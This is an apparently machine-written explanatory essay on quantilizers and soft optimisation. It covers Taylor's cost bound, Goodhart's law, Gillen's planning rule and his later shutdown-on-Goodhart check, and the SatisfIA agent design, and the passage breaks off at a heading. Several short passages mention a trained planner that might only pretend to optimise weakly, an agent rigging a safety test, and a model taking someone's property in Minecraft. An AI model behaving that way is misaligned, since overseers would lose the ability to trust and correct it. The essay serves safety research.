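# Quantilizers and Soft Optimisation: What Can Be Built by Hand and What Must Be Learned

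## What a quantilizer is and which of its parts have to be built

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that has to act on an imperfect statement of what its designers want. It starts from a distribution over plans that its designers trust to be tolerably safe on average, usually the plans a human might choose. It then keeps the fraction of that distribution with the highest expected scores and picks one plan from it at random, whereas the usual idealised agent picks the highest-scoring plan of all. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. It is the best-known form of soft optimisation, also called mild optimisation, which covers any method that deliberately limits how strongly a system selects for its stated goal.

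The idea of a quantilizer can be stated in a few sentences and comes with a theorem, but building one is harder. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how much of one engineers could write by hand, as an explicit algorithm whose steps they chose and can read, and how much would have to be learned in training.

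### Why maximising a proxy goes wrong

The proxy utility is the score that the system receives, and the true utility is what its designers want. The two can agree on almost every plan anyone has tried and still differ on the plan that scores highest. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a trained agent learned to collect points by driving in a small circle over a single boost and never finished the race. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives a higher-stakes example of an agent whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, and which therefore has no reason to avoid a plan that crashes the market.

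The general name for this is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The mildest is the regressional form, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but a coach who expects the trend to hold in full for the tallest squad will be disappointed. In the causal form, someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that cuts its link to the goal, and in the adversarial form, another agent manipulates the proxy.

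Quantilizers are mainly an answer to the remaining mechanism, extremal Goodhart. It occurs when hard selection pushes the system into situations unlike those in which anyone observed the proxy and goal together. Manheim and Garrabrant trace it to two sources. The proxy may be a simplification that fits the ordinary range and fails outside it, or the relation between proxy and goal may change at the extremes. The relation can change because the measurement goes wrong, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. It can also change because the world follows a different rule, as when the link between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air nearest the ground. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving a reward model, a network that scores another model's outputs. If longer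 answers were always better in its training data, the reward model scores length highly without limit, even past the point where more words help. Demski and Garrabrant find extremal Goodhart especially worrying because weak optimisation may show no sign of it.

How badly a proxy fails at its highest values depends on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ and examines how G behaves among the top values of M. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among those top values.

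That analysis assumed that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. In the case they call benign, both quantities are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. They prove that the expected goal then keeps growing in proportion to the threshold on M, even while the correlation between M and G shrinks to zero. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large where the goal is small. In that case, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises.

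Majka and El-Mhamdi represent optimisation as conditioning on a score M being above a threshold m, and letting m grow. A quantilizer also keeps only the plans that score above a threshold. Unlike a maximiser, it stops at a threshold that its designers fixed beforehand, and it draws its plans from a distribution they had some reason to trust.

In practice, designers usually cannot tell which of these cases they are in, because they have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy, as Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds a second source of error to the badly specified goal: training never produces a system that exactly satisfies its objective. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because no one can tell in advance where the proxy will fail. It also treats the damaging form of Goodhart's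 law as the plausible default. The tail results support a weaker claim, since they include benign cases too. But a designer who cannot rule out the damaging form still has a reason to want a limit that does not depend on knowing where the proxy fails.

### Taylor's definition and the bound on hidden cost

The definition needs three ingredients: a base distribution γ over plans, a proxy utility U, and a cut-off q between 0 and 1. Sort the plans by expected proxy utility, best first, and go down the list until the plans covered so far have a combined probability of q under γ. The quantilizer, written Q, draws from those plans in the proportions that γ gave them:

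Q(a) = γ(a)/q for a plan a in the top fraction, and Q(a) = 0 for every other plan.

If a plan straddles the cutoff, it receives whatever probability is left over. The fraction q measures probability, not the number of plans, so a plan that humans choose half the time takes up half the distribution, however many exotic alternatives exist. At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, which amounts to imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to plans that have some probability under the base distribution.

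MIRI presents the quantilizer as a way to formalise satisficing, the older idea of accepting any option that is good enough. A plain satisficer has only a threshold, so an extreme plan is as acceptable as a modest one if both meet it. In a quantilizer, the base distribution determines how likely each acceptable plan is, and a plan that people almost never choose stays improbable unless q is very small.

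The safety guarantee follows from the formula in one step. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, meaning the harm it does that the proxy utility leaves out, so that true utility is U(a) − c(a). Assume that hidden cost is never negative. Since Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q for every plan,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of its base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least E_Q[U] − k/q. The derivation doesn't depend on which plans are harmful, so the designers don't need a list of dangerous plans and don't have to trust any particular plan. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is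 very likely safe even for someone who cannot tell which apple is rotten.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same ignorance. The argument, which Carey restates with proofs, is short. Take any rival rule S, meaning any other distribution over plans, and let t be the largest factor by which S raises the probability of a single plan:

t = max S(a)/γ(a).

Suppose the designers know only that c(a) ≥ 0 and that E_γ[c] ≤ k. Then the entire hidden cost could fall on the one plan a* where the ratio S(a)/γ(a) is largest, with c(a*) = k/γ(a*) and zero cost everywhere else. The average cost under γ is then k, which the bound allows. The average cost under S is S(a*)·k/γ(a*) = t·k, which is the worst case for S.

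Now compare all the rules that multiply no plan's probability by more than t. The one with the highest expected proxy utility raises the best plans by the full factor t and runs out of probability exactly when it has covered the top 1/t of the distribution. That rule is the quantilizer with q = 1/t. Putting the two steps together,

worst case of S = E_S[U] − t·k ≤ E_Q[U] − k/q ≤ worst case of Q.

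So for every rule, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good. A rule that gives any probability to a plan outside the base distribution has no guarantee, because the hidden cost of such a plan could be anything. Carey points out that when plans form a continuum, each plan has probability zero under γ, so any method that settles on one best plan has an unbounded worst case. This includes methods that maximise a weighted sum of the proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour, which look like natural compromises between imitating and optimising.

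A good deal rests on the assumption that hidden cost is never negative. If ordinary plans also do unseen good, worth up to b, the base distribution may look fine on average only because large harms and large benefits cancel. A quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey extends the bound to this case, and the guarantee drops to

E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

At q = 0.1 the extra term is nine times b. Carey also shows that if the unseen part of utility has a floor but no ceiling, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If it has neither, only imitation has a guarantee. The optimality theorem therefore supports quantilizers only when we know that a task can go much worse than the score indicates but not much better. That condition seems to fit many bounded jobs well and open-ended activity in the world poorly, since ordinary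 actions there can have large consequences, good or bad.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 under the base distribution is catastrophic, and that the proxy ranks exactly those plans at the top. A quantilizer then draws a catastrophic plan with probability 0.0001/q. Suppose also that proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the base distribution, and that a catastrophe lowers true utility by 10,000 points. The average hidden loss under the base distribution is then 1 point.

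| Cut-off q | Chance of catastrophe | Average proxy score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 99.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 99.95 | about −900 |
| 0.0001 | certain | about 100 | about −9,900 |

With these numbers, some optimisation clearly helps. Average true utility peaks at roughly 86 with a cut-off of about 0.14, compared with 49 for imitation. Lowering the cut-off further brings tiny gains and large losses, but an operator watching only the proxy score would see steady improvement all the way down the table. This is close to what Demski and Garrabrant fear, that adjusting a setting will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

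The example is the worst case. If the proxy ranked the catastrophic plans no higher than any others, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 1 in 10,000 for almost any cut-off. Designers who do not know how the proxy treats such plans can use the bound to choose the cut-off, as Demski and Garrabrant suggest. They pick the largest expected hidden harm they will accept, r, and set q = k/r. If k is 1 point and r is 20, the cut-off is 0.05. This method requires an estimate of k, and it is unclear whether anyone could obtain one, or a base distribution worth trusting.

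### Optimisation power in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring how hard a system optimises by how small a target it hits relative to the space of possibilities. The score, in bits, is the number of times the full set of outcomes must be halved to leave only as many as are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a simple example in which a system reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. That outcome is in the best quarter, so the system scores 2 bits.

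The base distribution is the natural baseline for measuring a quantilizer's optimisation power, which is log2(1/q) bits, where q is the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.1 gives about 3.3 bits and a cut-off of 0.01 about 6.6. Each additional bit halves q and so doubles the bound on hidden cost, while the benefit depends on the task. In the worked example, additional bits soon bring almost no benefit, and catastrophe becomes certain at about 13.3 bits.

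This number is a ceiling for every plan at once, which is not true of every measure of distance from a trusted distribution. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* compares agents that maximise a score minus a penalty for straying from a base distribution. If the penalty applies to the largest log-ratio between the two distributions, the best policy is a quantilizer. If it applies to the average log-ratio, known as the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each plan's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The average can stay small even when one plan becomes much more likely. Suppose a plan has a base probability of one in a billion and a score so high that this policy chooses it 1% of the time, while all the other plans have equal scores. The average log-ratio is only about 0.2 bits, but the plan has become ten million times as likely, and the guarantee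 on hidden cost has weakened by the same factor.

Bits also add up over successive decisions, and MIRI's announcement acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes two decisions and quantilizes each separately with q = 1/8. Some pairs of choices become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. A single quantilizer with the same q, choosing among whole pairs, would make no pair more than 8 times as likely. Ten separate decisions at q = 0.1 add up to about 33 bits, a factor of ten billion. This matters little if the harms of the individual choices simply add together, but if a particular combination of choices can cause harm, the safe course is to treat the whole sequence as one plan. The agent then has an enormous space of plans to search.

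### The parts of a working system

As defined, a quantilizer needs only a base distribution, a cut-off and a way of ranking plans, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* lists just those. The definition assumes that each plan's expected score is known and that the plans in the top fraction can be found. A machine that acts therefore also needs a world model, which predicts what a plan would lead to so that the proxy utility can score the outcome, and a planner, which finds or generates plans.

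The planner is easy to confuse with the decision rule, and much of the disagreement depends on the difference between them. The decision rule specifies which distribution over plans the system should act from. For a quantilizer, it is the formula for Q given earlier, which does not include a method for finding plans. Many different planners could carry it out. If there are few enough plans, a program can list them all, sort them by score and draw from the top. If there are too many, it can draw a thousand plans from the base distribution, score them, and pick at random from the best ten, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for finite Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice among a limited set of states. The algorithm computes the quantilizing policy directly, in time that grows only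 polynomially with the size of the problem. One could also train a neural network to output plans and hope that their distribution is close to Q.

Conversely, a single search procedure can serve a maximiser, if it returns the best plan it found, or something like a quantilizer, if it picks at random from the better ones. The cost bound applies to the distribution the plans actually come from. If a planner departs from Q, by overlooking ordinary plans or by finding strange ones that are very rare under γ, the correct formula in the design document guarantees nothing about the system's behaviour.

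Each part can be hand-engineered or learned, and the choice for one does not settle the choice for the others.

| Part | Its job | Hand-engineered version | Learned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | Supplies trusted plans | Equal odds on every move in a list | A generative model trained on human actions |
| Proxy utility | Scores outcomes | The points in a game | A reward model trained on human ratings |
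| World model | Predicts what a plan leads to | The rules of chess | A network trained to predict what happens next |
| Cut-off | Sets how hard to select | A number the designers fix | A number tuned on data |
| Decision rule | Specifies the distribution to act from | The formula for Q | Whatever manner of selecting the training instils |
| Planner | Finds the plans | A loop that samples, scores and sorts | A network that outputs plans directly |

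*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent at one end of the range, with every part explicit. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward reaches a fixed threshold, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays. Its base distribution is uniform, its knowledge of the world is a record of the rewards it has seen, and its planner is a random walk. If the observed reward is corrupted in at most 0.1% of states, the agent's average shortfall per step stays below about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the agent has to visit every state first, it is confined to small worlds where no visit does lasting damage.

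Carey's experiments used a quantilizer that was partly written by hand and partly learned. People performed simple control tasks and played video games, a hand-written filter kept the best-scoring fraction of their attempts, and a neural network learned to imitate the attempts that remained.

Whether a quantilizer can be built by hand therefore depends on six parts, some far easier to build than others. The cut-off takes one line of code to write down, though choosing it well may take a theory. Nobody knows how to write down the distribution of things a sensible person might do, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human actions to stand in for it. The decision rule and the planner fall between these two in difficulty. The rule is easy to state, and how hard the planner is to build depends on how much optimisation power the task needs.

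There are three views on which parts of a quantilizer should be built by hand and which should be learned. The first, which is close to the position in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, is that a hand-built quantilizer can work up to some level of optimisation power, but competing with other AI systems requires a learned planner that training has pushed towards soft optimisation. The second is that the base distribution, proxy utility and world model can be learned, but people must write the decision rule themselves, so that they can read and check the limit on optimisation. The third is that the soft optimiser should itself be learned, because the base distribution will have to come from a trained model anyway and the same training can shape how the system selects actions.

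## The view that hand-building works up to a point

Jeremy Gillen stated this view most directly in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a January 2023 LessWrong post written during a training programme for alignment researchers. The post outlines an algorithm for planning with limited optimisation. Gillen calls building it by hand "completely plausible, at least for low to medium levels of optimization power", but thinks a general-purpose system powerful enough to be useful might need a learned planner.

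That forecast takes up two sentences of the post, with little argument for it. Most of the post is about the prior question of how hard a system should be allowed to optimise, given how accurately it represents its goal. The answer matters for hand-building because it determines how much optimisation power a safe planner could use.

### Deriving the cut-off from uncertainty about the goal

Designers can use Taylor's bound to set a cut-off if they know the average hidden harm of ordinary plans and the most harm they will accept. Gillen objects that they know neither. His construction starts instead from how reliable their proxy has been on ordinary plans, which they can measure.

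He replaces the single proxy utility with a distribution over utility functions, φ. For each plan π, φ gives a spread of possible true utilities between 0 and 1, usually narrow for familiar plans and wide for strange ones. A system could learn φ from examples of people doing a task well and badly, and from human ratings of the results.

The next ingredient is a generalisation bound, which in machine learning is an upper limit on a model's average error on new data from the same source as its training data. Write V(π) for the true utility of a plan. The error of φ on that plan is −log φ(V(π)|π), which is small if φ considered the true value likely and large if φ all but ruled it out. The bound is

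E_γ[−log φ(V(π)|π)] ≤ B,

where γ is the base distribution. Designers can estimate B by testing φ on rated examples that they kept out of its training, with a margin for sampling error.

This covers ordinary plans, but an optimiser favours unusual ones. Gillen extends the bound to them with Taylor's argument, which requires a cost that is never negative. He therefore adds a constant C, the logarithm of the highest density that φ gives to any value. If the agent draws its plans from a distribution p that makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, then

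E_p[−log φ(V(π)|π)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q.

So the harder the agent optimises, the more wrong φ may be about the plans it picks. Many different utility functions are consistent with this inequality. Call the set of them G(p). Gillen's rule is to choose the distribution with the best worst case over that set:

p* = argmax_p min_{V ∈ G(p)} E_p[V(π)].

Lowering q raises the expected score but also enlarges G(p), so the worst member of G(p) either stays as bad or gets worse. The best p is where further gains in score no longer make up for the worsening worst case. The calculation sets this cut-off, so nobody has to pick it.

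A case simpler than Gillen's has a solution on paper. Suppose that φ gives every plan a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, that φ is well calibrated and B exact, and that the best guesses spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the base distribution. Ignore the ends of the scale. The left side of the inequality is then half the average squared distance between the true utility and the best guess, in standard deviations. Under γ it equals 1/2, so under p it can reach 1/(2q). In the worst case, every plan the agent might pick is worth 1/√q standard deviations less than it seems. A quantilizer can therefore guarantee an expected utility of

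1 − q/2 − σ/√q,

which is highest when q = σ^(2/3).

| Uncertainty about utility (σ) | Best cut-off q | Optimisation power | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.2 bits | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 4.4 bits | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.985 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 8.9 bits | 0.997 |

Becoming ten times as certain about the goal allows only 2.2 more bits. The figures assume an even spread of scores, and a task in which a few rare plans are far better than the rest would justify a smaller q. But they illustrate a limit Gillen concedes, that his method needs very high certainty about value before it permits much optimisation. He expects this to hold back capabilities until methods for learning human values improve a great deal, and he admits that people will be tempted to bypass the limit.

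### The toy model

Gillen tried the rule on a toy problem with 40 possible plans, giving each a beta distribution (a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1) over its true utility. He made up the generalisation bound and set it at more than ten times the actual expected error, because theoretical bounds for neural networks tend to be loose. He cites a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven error bound of about 16% and an estimated true error of 1.8%. He used standard convex optimisation software to find the worst utility function for any given p, and what he calls a "hacky optimizer" to search for the best p.

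As the information about utility improved, the cut-off fell from 0.63 to 0.36, then 0.1 and finally 0.02. Optimisation power rose from about 0.7 to 5.6 bits. Gillen wanted an agent that behaves this way, optimising harder only when it has better grounds to trust its goal.

The solution was not always a quantilizer, and sometimes it gave the highest-scoring plans no probability. A plan's score is its average utility under φ, but its contribution to the guarantee also depends on how widely φ spreads that utility. Suppose one plan scores 0.85 but could plausibly be worth anything from 0.4 to 1, while another scores 0.8 and is almost certainly worth between 0.78 and 0.82. A utility function that puts the first plan at 0.5 is still quite consistent with φ, so the second plan is better to rely on. But if the designers know only that the average distance between proxy and true utility is below some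 limit, which is close to Taylor's assumption, the best rule is always a quantilizer.

In May 2023, Alex Altair asked on LessWrong, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* If the danger lies at the very top, an agent could sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the plan at the 99th. Gillen replied that choosing a single plan departs further from the base distribution than sampling from many, so it weakens the guarantee. But he was dissatisfied with the reason for planning around the worst case. If designers knew how the proxy's errors were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the plan there, although this calculation is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about the errors.

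A more general reason for caution about the max-min rule is that almost any way of restraining an agent is the best answer to some worst-case problem, as one reader of Gillen's post noted. This includes the KL penalty, a training term that penalises a model for its KL divergence from a reference model. Optimality in this sense is therefore little reason to prefer a rule. Gillen's rule deserves preference only if its worst case resembles the failures that designers actually face, and an invented bound on 40 invented plans is no evidence that it does. The toy model also shows little about hand-building, because a program can list all 40 plans, which removes the difficulty of finding good ones.

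### Building a plan step by step

A real agent cannot list all its possible plans, and Gillen considers it obviously impractical to sample an entire sequence of actions at once. His planner therefore samples a plan in parts. It draws the first part from p(π₁), the second from p(π₂|π₁), and so on, conditioning each part on all the earlier ones. If these conditional probabilities are exact, finished plans follow p exactly. The limit q then applies to the whole plan, which avoids the build-up of optimisation that comes from quantilizing each action separately.

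For a quantilizer, the probability of opening with action a is

p(a) = γ(a) × F(a)/q,

where F(a) is the fraction of the ways of continuing from a, weighted by γ, that end up among the top plans. Take q = 0.1 and two opening moves. People choose A 90% of the time, and 5% of its continuations reach the top tenth of all plans. They choose B 10% of the time, and 55% of its continuations do. The planner should open with A 45% of the time and with B 55% of the time, then continue only along paths that reach the top tenth. No complete plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before.

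Gillen suggests that a sophisticated planner would sample the parts in whichever order is easiest, which need not be chronological. It might start from the goal, work backwards to the conditions that intermediate states must meet, and then quantilize towards each of those states in turn. People often design experiments in a similar way, starting with the result that would settle the question and working back to the measurements and then the equipment.

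F is the hard part to calculate. To get it exactly, a program would have to consider every continuation of every opening move, which is the enormous search the stepwise method was supposed to avoid. To estimate it, the program must predict well how things will turn out after each move, and a system that can do that already has much of what makes a planner good. Gillen says the method seems natural "when you start with a powerful conditional model", meaning a model that can fill in any missing part of a plan given the rest. His toy model calculates how much to favour each plan by looking at all the plans together, and he asks readers for a fast way to do this locally, one plan at a time.

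Another reader objected that exact conditional probabilities are rare, and approximate ones bring back some of the original problem. If each of 50 steps makes its choice 10% more likely than it should be, the finished plan is about 117 times as likely as it should be. A planner meant to multiply any plan's probability by at most ten could then multiply some by more than a thousand.

Chance causes a separate difficulty, which Benjamin Kolb discusses in his proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization*. Taylor's quantilizer ranks complete policies (rules for how to act in every situation) by their expected utility, which already averages over luck. Kolb considers it infeasible to break that choice down into separate distributions over single actions. The obvious substitute is to rank whole courses of events and choose each action as if the agent were heading for a good one. But the agent doesn't control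 chance. Many of the courses of events with the highest returns might begin with a gamble that happened to pay off, so the agent would gamble more often than it should. Kolb proposes training a quantilizer with reinforcement learning, adapting an existing algorithm that already corrects for part of this problem.

### How much of the agent is built by hand

Gillen's agent gets most of its knowledge from training. The base distribution can be a model of what humans do, and φ can come from labelled examples. The planner relies on a conditional model of plans, which would also have to be learned for any broad range of tasks. Engineers would write little by hand beyond the agent's control flow, which consists of the max-min rule, the loop that queries the model for the next part of a plan, and perhaps the method for choosing which part to fill in next.

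A hand-built loop is still useful, because engineers could read the code, see where it limits optimisation, and change the cut-off without retraining anything. How much they can learn from the code depends on how the work is divided between the loop and the model. With a weak model, the loop has to do the searching, by trying many continuations and discarding most of them. If the model is very good at proposing steps that lead to success, most of the search has already happened inside it, and the loop only passes its suggestions along. As the model improves, a hand-built planner could therefore gradually become a learned one without any change to the code. This makes Gillen's distinction between the two kinds of planner less sharp than it sounds.

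### Where the limit of hand-building might lie

The post gives no number for "medium" optimisation power and no proof that hand-written planners fail beyond it. It offers only a rough comparison, in which a 0.001-quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions is about as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person. Gillen warns readers not to trust this intuition too much. The comparison would put such a person at about 10 bits, well beyond the toy model's 5.6 bits.

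But bits measure how rare a plan is, which is only loosely related to how hard it is to find. For a short task, about a thousand random draws and some scoring might be enough to find a 10-bit plan. For a long project in which each step depends on the last, a thousand draws might all be useless, or too hard to score. The limit of hand-building therefore probably depends on the task, the quality of the conditional model and how hard it is to search, rather than being a fixed number of bits. Gillen's main reason for learning the planner is competitiveness, since he recommends training for a "competitive implementation" of the algorithm.

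His own derivation suggests a complication that the post doesn't discuss. Uncertainty about the goal limits how hard the agent may optimise, while the weakness of a hand-built planner limits how hard it is able to. A learned planner raises only the second limit. In the simple case above, the rule would not permit 10 bits until σ was about 0.00003 on a scale from 0 to 1. If designers never know the goal that precisely, a learned planner might find plans faster or with fewer resources, but the rule would not let it optimise harder. So the argument for learning also requires that knowledge of the goal improve faster than hand-written planning does. That may well be true for narrow tasks with clear results, but it is much less obvious for open-ended ones.

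Even the lower ceiling holds only for outcomes that people can evaluate. Gillen concedes that a generalisation bound is little help in situations that had no chance of appearing in the training data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* is a post about a related method that relies on a known limit to the proxy's error. A commenter there gives the example of British officials who tried to eradicate snakes by paying for dead ones, which led people to farm them. Once the farms existed, the reward had nothing to do with what the officials wanted. Gillen's method handles this better than one that assumes the proxy is roughly right everywhere, because it allows for larger errors as the agent moves away from ordinary behaviour. But if no one had farmed snakes when the designers estimated B, they could have learned nothing about farms from the estimate.

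Gillen hopes that uncertainty is easier to learn than value. A system does not need to know how good every strange outcome is if it can learn to be less certain about outcomes further from its training data. This is plausible for outcomes that look strange. But "further" requires a measure of distance, and an outcome can resemble the training data in every respect the system tracks while differing in a way that affects its value.

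Better evaluation would help, and some researchers hope that AI systems can help people judge work they could not assess alone. Gillen was pessimistic about this in a later discussion of using AI to do research. He granted that such methods might make people's evaluations 20% more accurate when the AI doing the research is trying to mislead them, but he thought this was far too little.

Gillen notes that a planner trained towards soft optimisation might only pretend to optimise weakly in order to satisfy the training objective. Even without pretence, training may miss its target, and Maier and colleagues argue that it always does to some extent. Learning the planner, as Gillen's view requires, therefore gives up some of the assurance that made building by hand attractive.

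### What Gillen's later work changes

Gillen later ran a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer research projects. The team asked when an agent should hold back from maximising. Its June 2023 *AISC team report* argues, awkwardly for soft optimisation, that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility should simply maximise expected utility, because it has already allowed for the proxy's errors. In one example, the size of the error varies randomly from action to action, so a very high proxy score is mostly a sign of a large error. An agent that knows this prefers a modest score without needing a cut-off.

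The team did not think real agents could have such beliefs. Specifying the prior, the beliefs an agent starts with, is notoriously difficult, and computing the right update may be infeasible. An agent that maximises expected utility under a flawed estimate is still maximising a proxy. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski similarly asks why a mixture of imperfect utility functions should be safer to optimise than any one of them. Gillen's 2023 rule partly answers this because it guards against the worst utility function consistent with the evidence instead of maximising the average of φ. Soft optimisation is then a precaution against errors in the agent's account of its uncertainty. The team had not finished testing whether it works better than plain maximisation when beliefs are imperfect.

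In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen writes that after the training programme he believed language models were safe because they merely simulate, and that a little fine-tuning could turn them into superhuman helpers without making them dangerous. He later came to think this was wrong. A system that can do research has to overcome obstacles nobody foresaw, which requires choosing actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Gillen argues that a system this capable is goal-directed regardless of how much reinforcement learning went into it.

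In January 2024 he co-wrote a report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*, which takes the argument further. It concludes that AI systems capable of large-scale scientific research will likely pursue unwanted goals, even with significant countermeasures.

This weakens the learned half of the 2023 view more than the hand-built half. The inequality that sets q still holds, but it applies only to an agent whose plans come from p. The post's purpose was to build an assistant for alignment research, and it suggested training the planner if a hand-written one proved too weak. If training at that level tends to produce a system with its own goals, there is little reason to expect its plans to follow p. In a comment collected in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, Gillen called training AI systems that do not reflect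 on their own goals "not worth pursuing", at least for large-scale thinking.

One commenter on the shortform post disagreed, arguing that a system could be good at pursuing goals without having one fixed goal in every context. Gillen replied that this would be unstable, because a competent agent notices when its goals conflict. For example, someone who refuses free money on Tuesdays will regret it on Wednesday and try to change. Another commenter asked whether there must be some amount of optimisation pressure that is useful without being destructive. Soft optimisation rests on the hope that there is, but the discussion did not settle the question.

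Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025) proposes testing an AI's plan instead of limiting the strength of its search. It compares Goodhart's law to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data in a way that fails on new data. Engineers detect overfitting by testing a model on data they held back, and Gillen would similarly hold back part of the goal. For an AI that fetches coffee, the target goal might be hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The held-back validation goal might include normal water and energy use, no loud noises and no change in the number of people in the house. The AI plans only for the target goal, so if its plan also meets the validation goal, that is good evidence that the plan does not exploit a loophole.

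A planner with information about the check would search for ways around it, so Gillen builds the check into the agent's goal, which is to pursue the target if it is correctly specified and otherwise shut down. To find out which applies, the agent runs its planner on the target goal alone and tests the resulting plan. It must treat the answer as a fact it can discover but not influence, like a fact about the past. As a precaution, the designers give shutdown the higher utility, so that an agent able to rig the test would rig it in favour of shutting down. The scheme depends on running this planner without giving it any information that a test will follow. Gillen thinks this is feasible because game-playing programs routinely simulate opponents without giving the simulation any information that it is one.

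Like the 2023 algorithm, this is hand-written control flow around parts that it doesn't specify how to build. The designers must also install one particular belief in the agent's world model and make sure only the right evidence can change it, which Gillen admits could be very difficult in an advanced AI.

One critic argued that there is no principled distinction between a clever unexpected solution and an exploited loophole, so a check that blocks one will block the other. Gillen answered that a loophole exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that the validation goal should contain only things people want. His own coffee example doesn't fit this reply well, since it also requires the AI to use the kettle in the kitchen, which looks more like a guess about the method than something people want. He later conceded that the post may have included too many such expectations.

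In the same discussion, Gillen suggested that current language models rarely go to such extremes, perhaps because they "kinda quantilize by default". He was unsure whether this would still hold for a model inventive enough to find original plans. Another commenter thought it already failed to hold in some settings, and described Claude Sonnet taking wood from someone's house in Minecraft when asked to collect some.

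## The view that the decision rule must be written by hand

Gillen would let training take over the planner once a hand-written one became too weak. The SatisfIA team would not allow this for the part of an agent that chooses what to do. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads the project, in which about 15 part-time volunteers have worked on agents that pursue goals without maximising. Heitzig's *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), a sequence of posts by members of the team, sets out their working hypotheses. One is that people must hard-code the core decision algorithm and never let it emerge as a by-product of training. The team treats this as a premise, asking readers to accept it provisionally and see what follows.

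SatisfIA states goals as aspirations, which are target values or ranges that the agent should meet in expectation. For example, it would ask a climate-managing AI to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of asking it to maximise some function of temperature and GDP. A satisficer's goal is too loose for this purpose because it sets no upper limit. SatisfIA is not building a quantilizer, because it tries to avoid using a proxy utility or any other score of which more is always better. The hypothesis about hard-coding still applies to quantilizers, since the formula for Q is also a decision rule.

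### Reasons for hard-coding the rule

If people write the rule, they know in advance the principles by which the agent will choose, and they can check the rule's properties, ideally by proof. The team doubts that anyone could do the same for a trained network. Even if the designers stated a goal perfectly, checking that the network follows it might take more computation than anyone has.

The hypothesis leads to a modular agent, whose decision algorithm is separate from its world model. Engineers may train the world model, and the team expects them to, because no real agent starts with a perfect one. The hypothesis rules out a single large network that turns observations directly into actions. This excludes much of current AI, because systems built on language models do not separate prediction from choice in this way.

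This separation is stricter than in Gillen's loop, which leaves more of the choice to the learned model as that model improves. SatisfIA's algorithm uses its model only to predict what each action would lead to, and the written rule makes the choice however good the model becomes. But the program has to go through the actions itself, which is easy for a robot on a grid and much harder for an agent that writes software or negotiates contracts.

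The team also decided to assume a good world model at first and deal with learning later. This makes the mathematics easier and isolates the problems that belong to the decision rule. But the results describe an agent that already has a good world model, which is the hardest part to build.

### The algorithm step by step

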